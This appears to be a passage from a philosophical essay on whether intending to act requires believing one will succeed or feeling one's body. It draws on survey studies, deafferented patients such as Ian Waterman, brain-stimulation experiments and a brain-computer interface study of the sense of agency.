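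Alfred Mele went further with an example from basketball. With three seconds left, the Detroit Pistons are four points behind and Joe Dumars is about to take a foul shot. The team has a standing plan for this situation, but the players think it will probably fail after the first shot. Mele argues that Dumars can still intend to carry out his part of the plan, and that this intention helps him coordinate with his teammates. It can even lead him to form a further intention to explain the strategy in an interview after the game.

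The interview is a weak example, since Dumars can explain the strategy whether or not it works. Alonso thinks that Mele's argument faces serious difficulties, and that planning on an intention does require some attitude towards its success. But he argues that this attitude is reliance rather than belief. A climber with no better option may rely on an old rope without believing that it will hold. Similarly, if Nora addresses ten envelopes, she is relying on the tenth copy, and she will have wasted one envelope if it doesn't come out.

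So defenders of the belief theory can reply to each case, but no single reply works well for all of them. The reply that appeals to degrees of belief comes closest, but it requires them to give up the claim that a person who intends to do something believes outright that she will do it.

### Asking people who are not philosophers

All these arguments rely on judgements about what Nora or the patient intends, and the people making the judgements usually have a theory to defend. Vekony, Mele and Rose, in *Intentional Action Without Knowledge*, surveyed people who presumably had no theory to defend. They tested the claim that a person does something intentionally only if she knows, or is at least aware, that she is doing it. They did not use Davidson's carbon-copy example because many participants might never have come across carbon copies.

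They recruited 250 American adults online and gave each of them one of five stories about a skilled action. In one story Andy, who makes 92 per cent of his free throws, is practising alone in a gym. Just as the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts the power and thunder claps, so he can neither see nor hear the ball go in. In another version he is shooting a hockey puck into a bucket, and a beer bottle knocks him out for a moment as he hits the puck. Participants then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that Andy *knew* he was sinking the shot, that he was *aware* of sinking it, and that he *intentionally* sank it.

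In a second study, another 250 people read about habits. Suzy locks her front door every morning. One day she is so preoccupied that she locks it without being aware of it, and has to walk back from her car to check. Other stories were about turning off a coffee machine or kissing her son goodbye at preschool. The average ratings were:

| | Knew | Was aware | Did it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
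| Skilled actions | 2.38 | 2.20 | 5.06 |
| Habitual actions | 3.32 | 3.05 | 4.88 |

Since 4 is the midpoint, people on average agreed that Andy and Suzy had acted intentionally and disagreed that they knew what they were doing. The pattern was similar across the stories, with some exceptions. In a story about miniature golf, for example, the average for "intentionally" was 4.40, not reliably above the midpoint.

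The results about habits are less clear than those about skill. Many participants did not accept the story's premise that Suzy was unaware. Only 133 of the 250 rated both her knowledge and her awareness below 4. Among those 133, the average rating for "intentionally" was 4.38, slightly above the midpoint.

In an earlier survey by Alessandro Lanteri, which Vekony and colleagues discuss, a chief executive launches a product without knowing what it will do to the environment, and says he doesn't care. When the product caused harm, 58 per cent of participants said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, but when it helped, only 7 per cent said that he had helped intentionally. The executive knew equally little in both versions, so people's disapproval of him probably influenced their answers. Lanteri also didn't ask participants whether the executive knew what would happen. For these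 reasons, Vekony and colleagues used stories with morally neutral outcomes and asked about knowledge directly.

### Disputes over the wording

None of the three statements mentions belief. Someone who makes 92 per cent of his free throws probably expects this one to go in, even if he can't see it. Velleman could therefore agree with everything the participants said about Andy. He could also say that Suzy believed she was locking the door, since beliefs can be unconscious. These results challenge Anscombe's claim about knowledge, but they hardly challenge the theory that intention is or involves belief.

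The timing is also a problem. Andy knew that he was taking a shot for as long as he had any control over it, and the lightning struck only as he let go. The statement that he "knew that he was sinking it" is about the result, and participants had already read that he was completely unaware of that, so they had little choice about how to answer.

The word "intentionally" is also a problem for these surveys. In a later study, summarised in Florida State University's *Graduate students Renee Rushing and Romy Vekony publish article in Analysis*, Rushing and Vekony found that participants were willing to say that someone did a thing intentionally even when it did not happen, although nobody can intentionally sink a shot that misses. They conclude that either ordinary speakers are badly mistaken about intentional action or asking them about it directly is unreliable, and they think the second is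 more likely. Perhaps people hear "he intentionally sank it" as "he meant to sink it". If so, the ratings for Andy are better evidence of what people think he intended than of what they think he did intentionally.

Other experiments suggest that knowledge does matter to these judgements, but in a different way. According to one version of the claim that acting intentionally requires knowledge, people know what they are intentionally doing because they know *how* to do it (Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese, quoted in Shepherd and Carter 2022, *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*). In *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) tested cases in which a person's beliefs are true only by luck, such as someone opening a safe by following instructions with two mistakes that cancel out. They report that this kind of luck makes people less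 willing to say that someone knows how to do a thing, and less willing to say that she did it intentionally. This fits Andy's case, since he plainly knows how to shoot.

Kneer mentions a study by Mele and Fiery Cushman which suggests that people's judgements depend on how likely an action really is to succeed, not on how likely the agent thinks it is. If that is right, most people would say that Davidson's doubtful copier acts intentionally, and they might be unsure about Nora. Kneer also reports preliminary results in which people's judgements about *knowledge* also depend on the real chance of success. These results are hard to reconcile with the low ratings for Andy's knowledge, given his 92 per cent success rate, unless the explicit statement that he was unaware explains those ratings.

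### What a survey could settle

Vekony and colleagues say, without claiming to have refuted anyone, that a philosopher who disagrees with most competent speakers should explain why, because otherwise she may be analysing a different concept from the one she started with.

How much the survey results matter depends on what the philosopher is trying to do. If intention is a state whose nature we discover by studying how people act, then we can't learn what it is from a survey of how they use the word. Similarly, the fact that most people would call a tomato a vegetable is good evidence of how they use the word, but not of how a tomato should be classified botanically. But belief theorists themselves appeal to ordinary usage, as Paul Grice did with his conversation about the concert. Anyone who relies on ordinary usage can't dismiss what people say about Andy because they are not experts.

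A more useful survey would describe Nora and ask whether she *intends* to make ten copies and whether she *believes* she will, without asking what she does intentionally. It would vary her chance of success, say from 5 to 95 per cent, and include the cases where she fails. If most people said that she intends to make ten copies even when her chance is 30 per cent, and that she doesn't believe she will, that would be good evidence that the ordinary concept of intention doesn't include belief in success.

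### What the numb fist adds

If the cases succeed, and Nora does intend to make ten copies without believing that she will, then intention is not belief in success, but nothing follows about bodily feeling. Nora can feel the pen and the tension in her hand, so someone who thinks that intention in action requires bodily awareness could accept her case. They could also accept the case of the woman with the bills, since her intention is for the future.

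Setiya's patient is different because the anaesthetic takes away both her evidence and her feeling. If she intends to clench her fist, she intends it without believing that she is clenching it and without any sensation from her hand. Her case therefore counts against both the belief requirement and the bodily awareness requirement.

Kneer doubts that the example works. If the patient has only a 5 per cent chance of clenching her fist, he argues, her success is no more intentional than a beginner's bull's-eye. If she has recovered and her chances are normal, her pessimism shouldn't stop us from saying that she knows what she is doing. But even with a 5 per cent chance, she is trying to clench her fist, and she would be disappointed to learn that her fingers never moved. Kneer's argument concerns whether she acts intentionally and knows what she is doing, and it doesn't show that she lacks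 the intention to clench her fist.

The case has other limits as evidence about bodily feeling. The muscles that close the fingers are mostly in the forearm, so she would still feel them tighten if only her hand were anaesthetised. We have to imagine an anaesthetic that numbs the whole arm without stopping the muscles from working. She also presumably has what Searle called the experience of acting, since she is making an effort and knows it. And she had years of ordinary feeling in that hand before she fell ill. So the example is evidence against the claim that an intention to move needs sensation from the limb at the time, but not against the claim that it needs an experience of trying, or that a person must once have felt her body to form such intentions at all.

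## Patients who act without feeling their bodies

Doctors have treated people much like Setiya's imaginary patient with the numb fist. In 1855 the French doctor Landry described a man who could not feel where his limbs were or how they were moving. James quotes the report in *The Principles of Psychology*. With his eyes open, the man easily touched his thumb to each of his fingers. With his eyes closed, he could still move the thumb, but it met the right finger only by chance, and he groped in the air with each hand for the other. When Landry asked him to move a limb with his eyes closed, he did, but could not tell how far it had moved, or whether it had moved at all. When Landry stopped a limb from moving, the man did not notice and supposed that it had gone where he meant to put it.

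### What Landry's patient shows

Searle's story of the man who tries to raise his arm in a dark room goes back to reports like this one. Landry mentions neither a dark room nor a raised arm, but other doctors got the same result by holding a patient's numb arm still and telling him to lift his hand to his head. More importantly, Landry's patient was less sure than the man in Searle's story. Landry wrote both that the patient could not tell whether a movement had taken place and that he supposed it had. Perhaps the patient took success for granted until someone asked, as people who post a letter assume it will arrive. A belief theorist needs him to have believed that he was moving the limb, and supposing so may be enough. But a man who says he cannot tell whether his leg has moved also comes close to intending without believing.

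For Searle, the man had an intention in action that failed. McDowell thinks that dividing an action into an intention in action and a limb movement is philosophical theory, which nobody picks up just by learning to talk about what people do. Without that theory, one might prefer to say that the man merely *attempted* to move. This changes little, because what he meant to do still made it an attempt to move his leg, say, rather than to cough.

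*The Phenomenology of Agency* (2008) mentions sceptics who deny that there is anything it is like to be an agent. They would presumably say that the man had only a false belief about his leg, and no experience of moving it. But the false belief still needs explaining, and James explained it by habit. All our lives, willing a movement has been followed by the feeling of having moved, unless something resisted. The two become so closely associated that the first can produce a hallucination of the second. Readers can test this with an experiment that James took from a writer named Sternberg. They rest a palm on a table, with the forefinger over the edge and bent under as far as it will go, and then try to bend its last joint further without looking. Many people think the joint bends further, although it cannot.

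This explanation starts from the man's will to move. If Landry had falsely told him that a nurse had just shifted his leg, he would also have been wrong about where his leg was, but he would not have thought that he had moved it. So his mistake is evidence that he intended to move his leg, but it can't replace that intention in the explanation.

*The Phenomenology of Agency* uses "experience" in a sense that allows a person to experience something as being so when it is not. In this sense the man could have experienced himself as moving his leg, and as being in control of it, while it lay still. If he did, he had the experience of acting without sensation in the leg. Landry's report doesn't quite establish that he did, because it describes what he supposed and not what trying felt like. Still, it would be strange if trying to move his leg had felt no different from lying there and waiting.

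### Where the feeling of effort comes from

James would have been wary of concluding that trying is independent of bodily sensation. Many psychologists of his time, including Wilhelm Wundt, believed in a "feeling of innervation", a direct feeling of the signal the brain sends to the muscles. If this feeling exists, Landry's patient could have had it without any sensation from his body. James denied that it exists and held that people feel effort only through sensations from the muscles, joints and skin, or through memories of those sensations.

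He cited the psychologist Hugo Münsterberg, who felt a slight tension in the right side of his head when he lifted something with his right arm, even though the signal to that arm comes from the left side of the brain. Münsterberg concluded that he was feeling his head muscles contract in sympathy, in the same way that people frown and clench their teeth when they exert themselves fully.

If James was right, Landry's patient may have felt himself trying because his jaw tightened or because he remembered how his leg used to feel. The case would then show that someone can experience acting without sensation from the limb they are trying to move, but not that they can do so without any bodily sensation.

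Paralysed people might provide the stronger result. The neurologist Henry Charlton Bastian wrote in 1869 that a man trying to move completely paralysed legs is aware only of "his utter powerlessness". Bastian describes the man's volition as a purely mental act, without any feeling of expended energy. If so, the man wills without the bodily part of the feeling of effort. But Bastian tells readers what such a man will say if asked, and does not report what any particular patient said. James quotes him as an exception to other reports, in which people do feel effort when they try to move a paralysed limb.

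Bastian's man also probably does not intend to move his legs. James began his chapter by distinguishing willing from wishing. Someone who wants a thing but thinks it is beyond her power merely wishes for it. Searle likewise holds that a person can intend to do A only if she believes A is possible. A man who has known for years that his legs are paralysed can try to move them because a doctor asks him to, but he can hardly intend to succeed. If a brain implant turned his attempts into movements of a cursor, he could intend to move the cursor. The woman who became paralysed overnight and does not know it is a better example of someone who still intends to move despite a complete loss of movement.

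Other people can feel a limb but cannot control it. Polio can paralyse a leg and leave its feeling intact. In anarchic hand, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, a person's hand grabs things or undoes buttons against her wishes, although she may feel everything it does. Cases like these show that feeling a limb, even feeling it move, is not sufficient for intending to move it, but they have no bearing on whether it is necessary.

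According to James, most amputees, by contrast, still feel the missing limb and can give themselves the feeling of moving it at will. A man without a foot may feel himself wiggling his toes. James explained this by habit too. So a person can have bodily awareness of a foot that he no longer has, though he may well need to have had one.

### O'Shaughnessy and Ian Waterman

O'Shaughnessy held that action is impossible without awareness of the position of one's limbs. Howe's *Proprioceptive Awareness and Practical Unity* (2018) discusses O'Shaughnessy's example of a man who suddenly loses all proprioceptive awareness of one arm. The man can see the arm vividly and knows exactly where it is, but O'Shaughnessy claimed that he could not move it in the direct way people ordinarily move their arms.

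O'Shaughnessy thought that people can act only with what they feel from the inside. A woman who moves a chair, for example, acts *on* the chair *with* her arms. On his view, she experiences an arm as part of herself when she feels it from the inside. If she can only see it, it appears to her as another object in the room, like the chair.

Ian Waterman, often called IW in the scientific literature, is a real person in much the same position as O'Shaughnessy's imaginary man. In early adulthood he lost all proprioception from the collar down, along with most of the feeling in his skin, a condition called deafferentation. Howe explains that in rare cases a viral infection leads the immune system to attack the nerves that carry these sensory signals to the brain. The attack spares the nerves that carry commands from the brain to the muscles.

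At first Waterman could not get out of bed. He could make his limbs move, but not in the way he wanted. With enormous effort he learned to use his eyes instead of the missing sense, and he became able to walk, dress and live independently. He can direct a part of his body, if a little stiffly, as long as he can see it. When he can't see it, he has to start from where he thinks he left it. His movements then tend to be inaccurate, partly because an unseen limb drifts.

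Howe concludes that O'Shaughnessy was wrong. Waterman's movements are basic actions, meaning that he doesn't perform them by doing something else. He raises his right arm directly, whereas someone with a paralysed right arm might have to lift it with her left.

The older cases suggested the same conclusion but were harder to interpret. The boy whose raised arm sank without his noticing was a patient of a doctor named Strümpell. He watched his arm through every movement. When Strümpell asked him to point to the left with his eyes shut, he usually lifted the arm straight in front of him and then groped about. Another of Strümpell's patients could not move his arm at all unless his eyes were open, however hard he tried. Patients diagnosed with hysteria, however, wrote whole sentences with a numb hand and their eyes closed. James agreed with the French psychologist Alfred Binet that these patients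 had not really lost the feeling in their hands, and that the sensations were reaching a part of the mind that had split off from the rest.

Binet's worry is a good one, though his theory sounds odd today. Some people with brain damage report feeling nothing in an arm and can only guess when asked to say where it was touched, yet they point accurately to the place with their other hand. Their nervous systems are evidently still using information from the arm. Waterman's illness destroyed the nerves that would have carried such information, so this explanation is much less plausible for him. That makes him a better counterexample to O'Shaughnessy than someone who merely reports feeling nothing.

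A defender of O'Shaughnessy could reply that Waterman still feels his head and neck, and that awareness of at least some part of the body may be necessary for action. Waterman's case doesn't refute this claim, but the claim is much weaker than the original one. O'Shaughnessy imagined a man who had lost the feeling in only one arm, and held that he would be unable to move that arm even though he could feel the rest of his body.

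The early weeks of Waterman's illness are more revealing about what intention requires than his recovery is. Howe says that his movements then were "attempts at action" more than actions. He could neither feel his arm nor control it, but he was trying to do particular things with it. Otherwise, no movement could have gone right or wrong, and he could not have learned from his mistakes. He seems to have kept the ability to *intend* a movement when he had lost both the feeling of his limbs and the skill of using them.

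### Wong on remote control

Hong Yu Wong agrees that cases like Waterman's refute O'Shaughnessy, but he thinks bodily awareness still explains something about how most people act. Howe quotes Wong's description of Waterman as "like a pilot in his body vessel". Waterman has to pick out the limb by eye, attend to it, and steer it, whereas most people reaching for a coffee think about the coffee and don't have to attend to their arm.

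The image of the pilot comes from Descartes, who denied that the soul is in the body as a pilot is in a ship. Howe points out that Descartes thought a soul related to its body in this way might still be able to move the limbs, but would need a closer union to have feelings and appetites. Waterman's case might therefore have surprised Descartes less than it would have surprised O'Shaughnessy.

Wong proposes that people can act with their bodies in the ordinary way, rather than as if by remote control, only if they have the *capacity* to feel their bodies from the inside. They need not use that capacity during each movement. The proposal is therefore compatible with Schwitzgebel's beeper study, since people who seldom notice any feeling in their feet could presumably feel them if they paid attention.

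It is difficult to say what "like remote control" means in this proposal. If it means steering a limb by watching it instead of feeling it, it is unsurprising that people who cannot feel their limbs act this way. If it means having to attend to the limb, a beginning violinist who stares at her fingers and thinks about where to put each one would also be operating them by remote control, and she doesn't seem to be. In a related criticism, Howe agrees that Waterman acts with less ease and more thought than other people, but does not think this can be all that makes his control remote.

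Howe notes that Wong later added a more specific explanation. People who feel their bodies can imagine making a movement, and so grasp which movements are open to them. This explanation is more informative because researchers could test how well deafferented people imagine movements.

On either version, Wong's thesis is about a way of acting. Waterman's way of acting differs from other people's, but he intends to pick up the cup just as they do. He may even need more intentions, since he has to think about how to move his hand as well as the cup.

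### Howe's argument from unity

Howe makes a stronger claim for proprioception. She accepts that Waterman acts without it, but argues that it does something for an agent that sight cannot.

A woman with normal feeling who sees a glass to her left knows, just from seeing it there, roughly how she would have to move her hand to reach it. Howe argues that people see things in relation to their whole body as they feel it, including the hand they might reach with, and not just in relation to their eyes. The argument draws on Christopher Peacocke's observation that someone who turns only her head towards Buckingham Palace sees it as being to one side, even if the view is exactly the one she would have facing it. If Howe is right, then for someone who can feel her hand, seeing where the glass is already involves locating it in relation to the hand.

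A woman with Waterman's condition feels her body only from the neck up. She can't tell how to move her hand just from seeing a glass to her left, so she has to look for her hand as well. Howe thinks this changes how she plans the movement, beyond giving her the hand's location. On this view, she now works out a path from the hand to the glass, and where either is in relation to *her* no longer matters. She would think in much the same way if she were calling out "left a bit" to a friend reaching for a glass on a high shelf. Howe concludes that such a woman is divided as an agent, because she sees the world from one place and acts from another.

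Howe finds support in another deafferented patient, GL, whom Jonathan Cole and Jacques Paillard described in 1998. When GL can see her hand, she points at objects as accurately as other people do. When she has to point at a small light in a dark room, she does far worse than they do. Howe takes this to show that GL has trouble when she has to rely on the target's position relative to herself.

But the simpler view predicts the same result. GL cannot see her hand in the dark, so she does not know where it is starting from, and anyone who didn't know that would point badly. A better test would light up her hand for a moment and then the target, so that she never saw the two together. If she still pointed well, she would have to be combining where each was relative to herself, which Howe thinks she does not do. It would favour Howe if she pointed badly even though her hand had not drifted.

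The comparison with the friend's hand also needs care. Howe grants that the two cases differ in other ways, and one difference is very important here. The woman with Waterman's condition just moves her hand, without giving it instructions and waiting for it to obey. Someone threading a needle also watches the thread and the eye of the needle and works out a path between them, and nobody would call her a divided agent.

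Even if Howe is right about unity, a person could lack it and still have intentions. Her argument is about how directly a person can tell, from seeing a glass, what she can do with it. The woman with Waterman's condition has more to work out before she reaches for the glass, but Howe never suggests that she doesn't intend to reach for it.

### Knowing whose arm is moving

Losing proprioception also changes how a person knows that a moving arm is her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone sitting with others around a small table. If she looks down and sees crossed legs, she may mistake her neighbour's legs for her own. If she *feels* that her legs are crossed, she can't make that mistake, because she feels only her own legs. Philosophers say that a judgement based on this feeling is immune to error through misidentification.

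Waterman has no such feeling of position below the neck. He judges that his arm is going up from what he sees, and in principle he could be looking at somebody else's arm. But he is also trying to raise his arm, and he sees an arm rise as he tries. A mirror might deceive him by showing him another man's arm rising at that moment, but it could not make him wonder whether he or the other man was trying to raise *his* arm. This suggests that people can ascribe attempts to themselves without feeling their bodies, and that bodily feeling adds knowledge of whether the attempt is working.

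With his eyes closed, Landry's patient knew which limb he meant to move but did not know whether it was moving. This fits Searle's view that the walker on his way to Hyde Park knows what he is trying to do, but it is harder to reconcile with Anscombe's view that the walker also knows what is happening. If sensations can cause such knowledge without being evidence for it, Anscombe could reply that a person who loses the sensations may lose the knowledge too, even though it never rested on observation.

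### What the patients had before they fell ill

Only a few cases of deafferentation are well documented, and Waterman's is probably the most studied. It is risky to generalise about how people act without proprioception, because the cases are so few and the nineteenth-century patients differed from one another. The small number doesn't weaken the case against O'Shaughnessy, however.

None of these people lacked bodily awareness altogether. Waterman kept the feeling in his head and neck, and people with his kind of nerve damage usually still feel pain and temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists balance, hunger and thirst as forms of bodily awareness, and balance depends partly on organs in the inner ear. Strümpell's boy came closest to losing it all, but he complained of dizziness when the doctors let his head hang down. These patients can also see their bodies, and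 it would be much harder for them to learn to control a limb they could neither feel nor see.

Waterman also had a normal childhood and youth in which to learn what it is to raise an arm. James would have thought this essential, because he argued that a person can will a movement only after it has happened by reflex or by accident and left a memory. Waterman seems to have lost access to his habits of movement, since Howe says that deafferented people do. But he still knew what he was trying to get his arm to do, and on James's view he knew it from experience.

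However, James said that, strictly speaking, it would be enough to remember the effects of a movement that one could see or hear, without remembering how it felt. He mentioned a tenor who sang just as accurately after cocaine had numbed his vocal cords, and suggested that the singer was guided by his ear. So even on James's theory, a person who had always seen her arm move and never felt it could in principle learn to raise it on purpose. Waterman's case can't confirm this, because he had felt his arms move for years before he had to rely on watching them.

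A being that never had a body is even further from the cases these doctors described than James's imaginary learner, who at least has an arm to watch. Waterman's case is evidence that a person can intend to move a limb she can no longer feel, but it does not show whether she could have formed such an intention without ever having had a body. Howe suggests that someone with no proprioception would still see things as nearer or farther away, perhaps from a single point in space, but she is not sure that there could be such a person.

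## Experiments on the sense of control

Landry's patient thought he had moved a limb that the doctor was holding still, but Landry did not record whether the man had felt in control of it. Psychologists now study that feeling directly and call it the sense of agency. They have stimulated people's brains, shown people false pictures of their own movements, and connected a paralysed man's brain to a device that moves his hand.

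The sense of control differs from both intention and a later judgement of responsibility. When a computer freezes, its owner still intends to save her work but no longer feels in control of anything on the screen. A man who elbows a vase off a shelf while reaching for a book may accept that he broke it, though he never felt in control of the vase. Most experiments record only what people say afterwards, so readers need some care to tell which of the three an experiment has measured.

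### The comparator model

Many of these experiments test some version of the comparator model, which grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. Suppose a woman reaches for a cup. Drawing on *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* and on Mylopoulos (2014), in *Agentive awareness is not sensory awareness*, one can set out the process in six steps:

1. She has a goal, picking up the cup, and her motor system represents the state that her arm should reach.
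2. The motor system sends a command to her muscles.
3. A copy of the command goes to what researchers call a forward model. This combines the copy with an estimate of her body's current state, and predicts how the movement will look and feel.
4. Her arm moves, and her senses supply feedback.
5. The motor system compares the feedback with the prediction and with the goal, and corrects the command if necessary.
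6. If the feedback matches the prediction, she has a sense of control. If it doesn't, the sense of control is weaker or absent.

The prediction is useful because feedback takes time to arrive, so a system that relied on feedback alone would correct its errors slowly.

Only the feedback has to come from the senses, and it need not be a feeling in the arm. She could watch her hand instead, as Ian Waterman does, or her nervous system could use signals from her arm without her feeling anything. So the model does not imply that a sense of control requires conscious bodily sensation, and none of the steps requires a conscious belief. According to *The Forward Model*, beliefs matter later, when a person judges whether she was the one who did something. The comparison contributes to that judgement but is not enough to explain it.

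On this model, the woman has the goal before there is any feedback to compare, so the goal cannot come from her sense of control. When her hand starts to go wrong, the mismatch weakens her sense of control and also leads to a correction. She must still intend to pick up the cup, or there would be nothing to correct. So even if her intention in action lasts as long as the reaching does, there is reason to doubt that it includes the sense of control.

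Researchers disagree about what the brain compares. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* explains that the original version of the model compared the intention with the predicted result, before the action had any effect. Later versions compare the prediction with the actual result, and some recent ones identify the sense of control with awareness of the prediction. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* argues that comparing the goal with the feedback is enough. If the comparison happens before feedback arrives, as in the original version, someone whose limb fails to move could briefly feel in control of a movement that never takes place.

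### Stimulating the brain

Penfield's patients told him that he, not they, had moved their limbs. Mylopoulos notes that the movements were smooth and coordinated, and looked voluntary to an observer. What the patients said is easy to explain on the comparator model, because Penfield's electrode produced the movements without the usual preparation, so there was presumably no prediction for the feedback to match.

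Penfield, however, recorded his patients' judgements about who had moved the limb. They may have judged that he moved it because they lacked a feeling of control. But they also knew that he was stimulating their brains and that they had not meant to move, which would have been reason enough to say that he had done it.

Later researchers produced something closer to an intention. Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, worked with 13 people who had electrodes on the inner surface of the brain in preparation for epilepsy surgery. Part of that surface is the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. The researchers stimulated 299 sites while the patients named pictures on cards, and 129 of the sites produced a response, usually a visible movement. At 15 sites, in four patients, stimulation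 produced an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen. At six sites, in three patients, it produced a feeling of movement although nothing moved.

When the researchers raised the current at a site that had produced an urge to move, they sometimes got a movement, but not always the one the patient had felt an urge to make. The movement was often nearer the trunk and occasionally in a different limb.

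Such urges may be rare. Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex*, reviewed 452 stimulations of a similar region in 38 epilepsy patients and found only two urges without a movement. The clinicians had asked the patients to describe anything they noticed after each stimulation, so the patients could have mentioned any urge they felt. Fried and colleagues used different currents and counted differently, but their results on urges come from only four people.

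An urge is not an intention. Someone at a concert can have a strong urge to cough and intend not to. Feeling that one's arm is about to move is even further from intending to move it, since a person can feel a muscle spasm coming.

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. When the stimulation was applied to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients reported wanting to move. Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, says that the urges in an earlier study had felt irresistible and alien to the patients' own will, whereas these patients spoke of "will" and "desire" without prompting. In an exchange quoted in Discover's *found a part of the brain that makes you want to move*, a researcher asked a 76-year-old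 man whether he had moved, and he said no, but that he had felt a desire to roll his tongue in his mouth.

With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although muscle recordings showed no activity. One man first felt a desire to lick his lips. After a stronger pulse, he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

His question makes it doubtful that he had intended to say anything in particular, since people who speak on purpose normally know what they were trying to say. He seems to have had the impression of having spoken without any such intention. If so, the experiment produced desires at low currents and false beliefs about movement at high ones, and it is unclear whether it ever produced an intention.

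The false beliefs are also hard to explain with the standard comparator model. Desmurget suggested that the stronger pulse reached areas that simulate how a movement should unfold. If so, the patient's brain predicted a movement but got feedback from a still mouth, and according to the comparator model he should have felt that he had tried to speak and failed. Instead he felt that he had succeeded, which fits better with the view that a prediction alone can produce the experience of moving.

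Stimulating the premotor cortex, which is further forward, had the opposite effect. Bownds (2009), in *new brain correlate of intention*, reports that patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied moving. Yong describes a man who bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, and said he had felt nothing. Penfield's patients, by contrast, had noticed their limbs moving.

These patients all had epilepsy or a brain tumour, which may have affected the results. Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues therefore used magnetic pulses on healthy volunteers in *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2010). In the main experiment, a tight cuff blocked nerve signals to and from the forearm and hand of ten people. In another, they used a spinal injection to block signals to and from the legs, and analysed the results for six people.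 The volunteers relaxed with their eyes shut and rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly they felt a movement.

Pulses over the primary motor cortex or the premotor cortex produced a stronger feeling of movement than pulses over a comparison area. When the pulses were over the premotor cortex, the feeling depended less on whether the nerves were working. Christensen and colleagues think the pulses produced a copy of a motor command, which people experienced as movement. This is good evidence that people can feel a limb move without any signal from it. But the experiment didn't measure the sense of control, because the volunteers were trying to relax and nobody asked whether they felt in control.

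The study by Christensen and colleagues also conflicts with the results from surgery. Desmurget and colleagues found that parietal stimulation made people feel movements and premotor stimulation did not, whereas Christensen and colleagues used a parietal area as their comparison. The two teams may not have stimulated quite the same places, and a magnetic pulse through the skull is a very different stimulus from an electrode on the brain. It would be premature to conclude from either study where in the brain intentions arise.

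### False feedback

People can control a movement without noticing how they are doing it. In an experiment by Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod (1998), healthy volunteers drew lines towards a target on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand, and they saw only a line on a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted the line to one side, so they had to steer the hand the other way to make the line look straight. They managed this, but when asked which direction the hand had moved, they greatly underestimated how far it had gone to the side.

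Unlike Waterman, these people had normal feeling in their hands, but they seem to have relied on what they saw. The experiment measured how well they knew what their hands were doing. They clearly intended to draw a straight line to the target, and on the screen they did.

*Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a review, reports that distorting or delaying what people see or hear consistently lowers their sense of control, as the comparator model predicts. So the nervous system can apparently correct a small mismatch without the person noticing, while a larger one makes her feel that something is wrong.

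### The interval between action and effect

People asked whether they feel in control may simply work out the answer. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues described an effect that seemed to avoid this problem. A participant watches a moving clock hand and presses a button, which sounds a tone after a short delay. She then says where the hand was when she pressed the button or when she heard the tone. *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* explains that people judge the press to be a little later than they do when no tone follows, and the tone a little earlier than when they hear it without pressing the button. The interval between the two therefore seems shorter than it is.

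Haggard and colleagues named this effect intentional binding because it did not occur when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch. *Beyond the "urge to move"* also cites the absence of the effect in passive movements, and adds that the effect is related in some cases to people's explicit judgements of control. Many researchers later treated the shortened interval as a measure of the sense of control.

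Later results make this doubtful. *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* reports that the interval also shrinks when people watch someone else make the movement, even though people don't feel in control of another person's movements. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that the effect was no stronger when people could predict which result their action would have, so it may depend little on the predictions in the comparator model.

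*On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* goes further, arguing that the early comparisons with involuntary movements used flawed methods and that newer studies have found a comparable shortening without any intended action. On this view, people judge two events to be closer together in time when they think one caused the other. That would explain why watching another person's movement has the same effect. It would also explain the results with magnetic pulses, since someone whose finger twitches because of a pulse has little reason to think the twitch caused the tone.

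*A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* maintains that the interval shortens only when there is intention as well as causation, so the matter is not settled. But if the interval can shorten as much without an intention, a shortened interval does not show that a person felt in control, let alone that she intended anything.

### Moving a paralysed hand

A brain–computer interface records a person's brain activity and uses it to operate a device. It lets researchers separate an attempt to move from the movement itself, which is almost impossible in people whose nerves are intact. The most informative results come from one man who cannot move his hands because of a spinal cord injury in his neck. He has 96 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the right hand. A computer uses their signals to identify the movement he is attempting, then electrically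 stimulates his forearm muscles so that his own hand makes it.

In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) told the participant on each trial to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. On half the trials, they produced the opposite of the movement they had asked for. In the first experiment (155 trials), he saw the movement on a virtual arm while his muscles received stimulation too weak to move his hand. In the second (243 trials), he felt his real hand move but could not see it. In the third (448 trials), he both saw and felt movement, and what he saw could match or conflict with what he felt. After each trial, he said whether he had felt in control.

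| What he saw | What he felt | Felt in control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct movement | Uninformative | 93.8% |
| Opposite movement | Uninformative | 5.2% |
| Uninformative | Correct movement | 97.5% |
| Uninformative | Opposite movement | 8.8% |
| Correct movement | Correct movement | 100% |
| Opposite movement | Correct movement | 68.9% |
| Correct movement | Opposite movement | 52.2% |
| Opposite movement | Opposite movement | 7.6% |

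When the participant tried to close his hand and it opened, he almost never felt in control, though he presumably intended the same thing as on the trials when it closed. His sense of control therefore changed greatly while his intention stayed the same, which is strong evidence that they are different states.

It is weaker evidence that he could intend a movement without any experience of acting, because the researchers asked about the movement that took place. He could deny controlling the opening of his hand and still have felt himself trying to close it, just as someone pushing a car that will not move feels herself trying.

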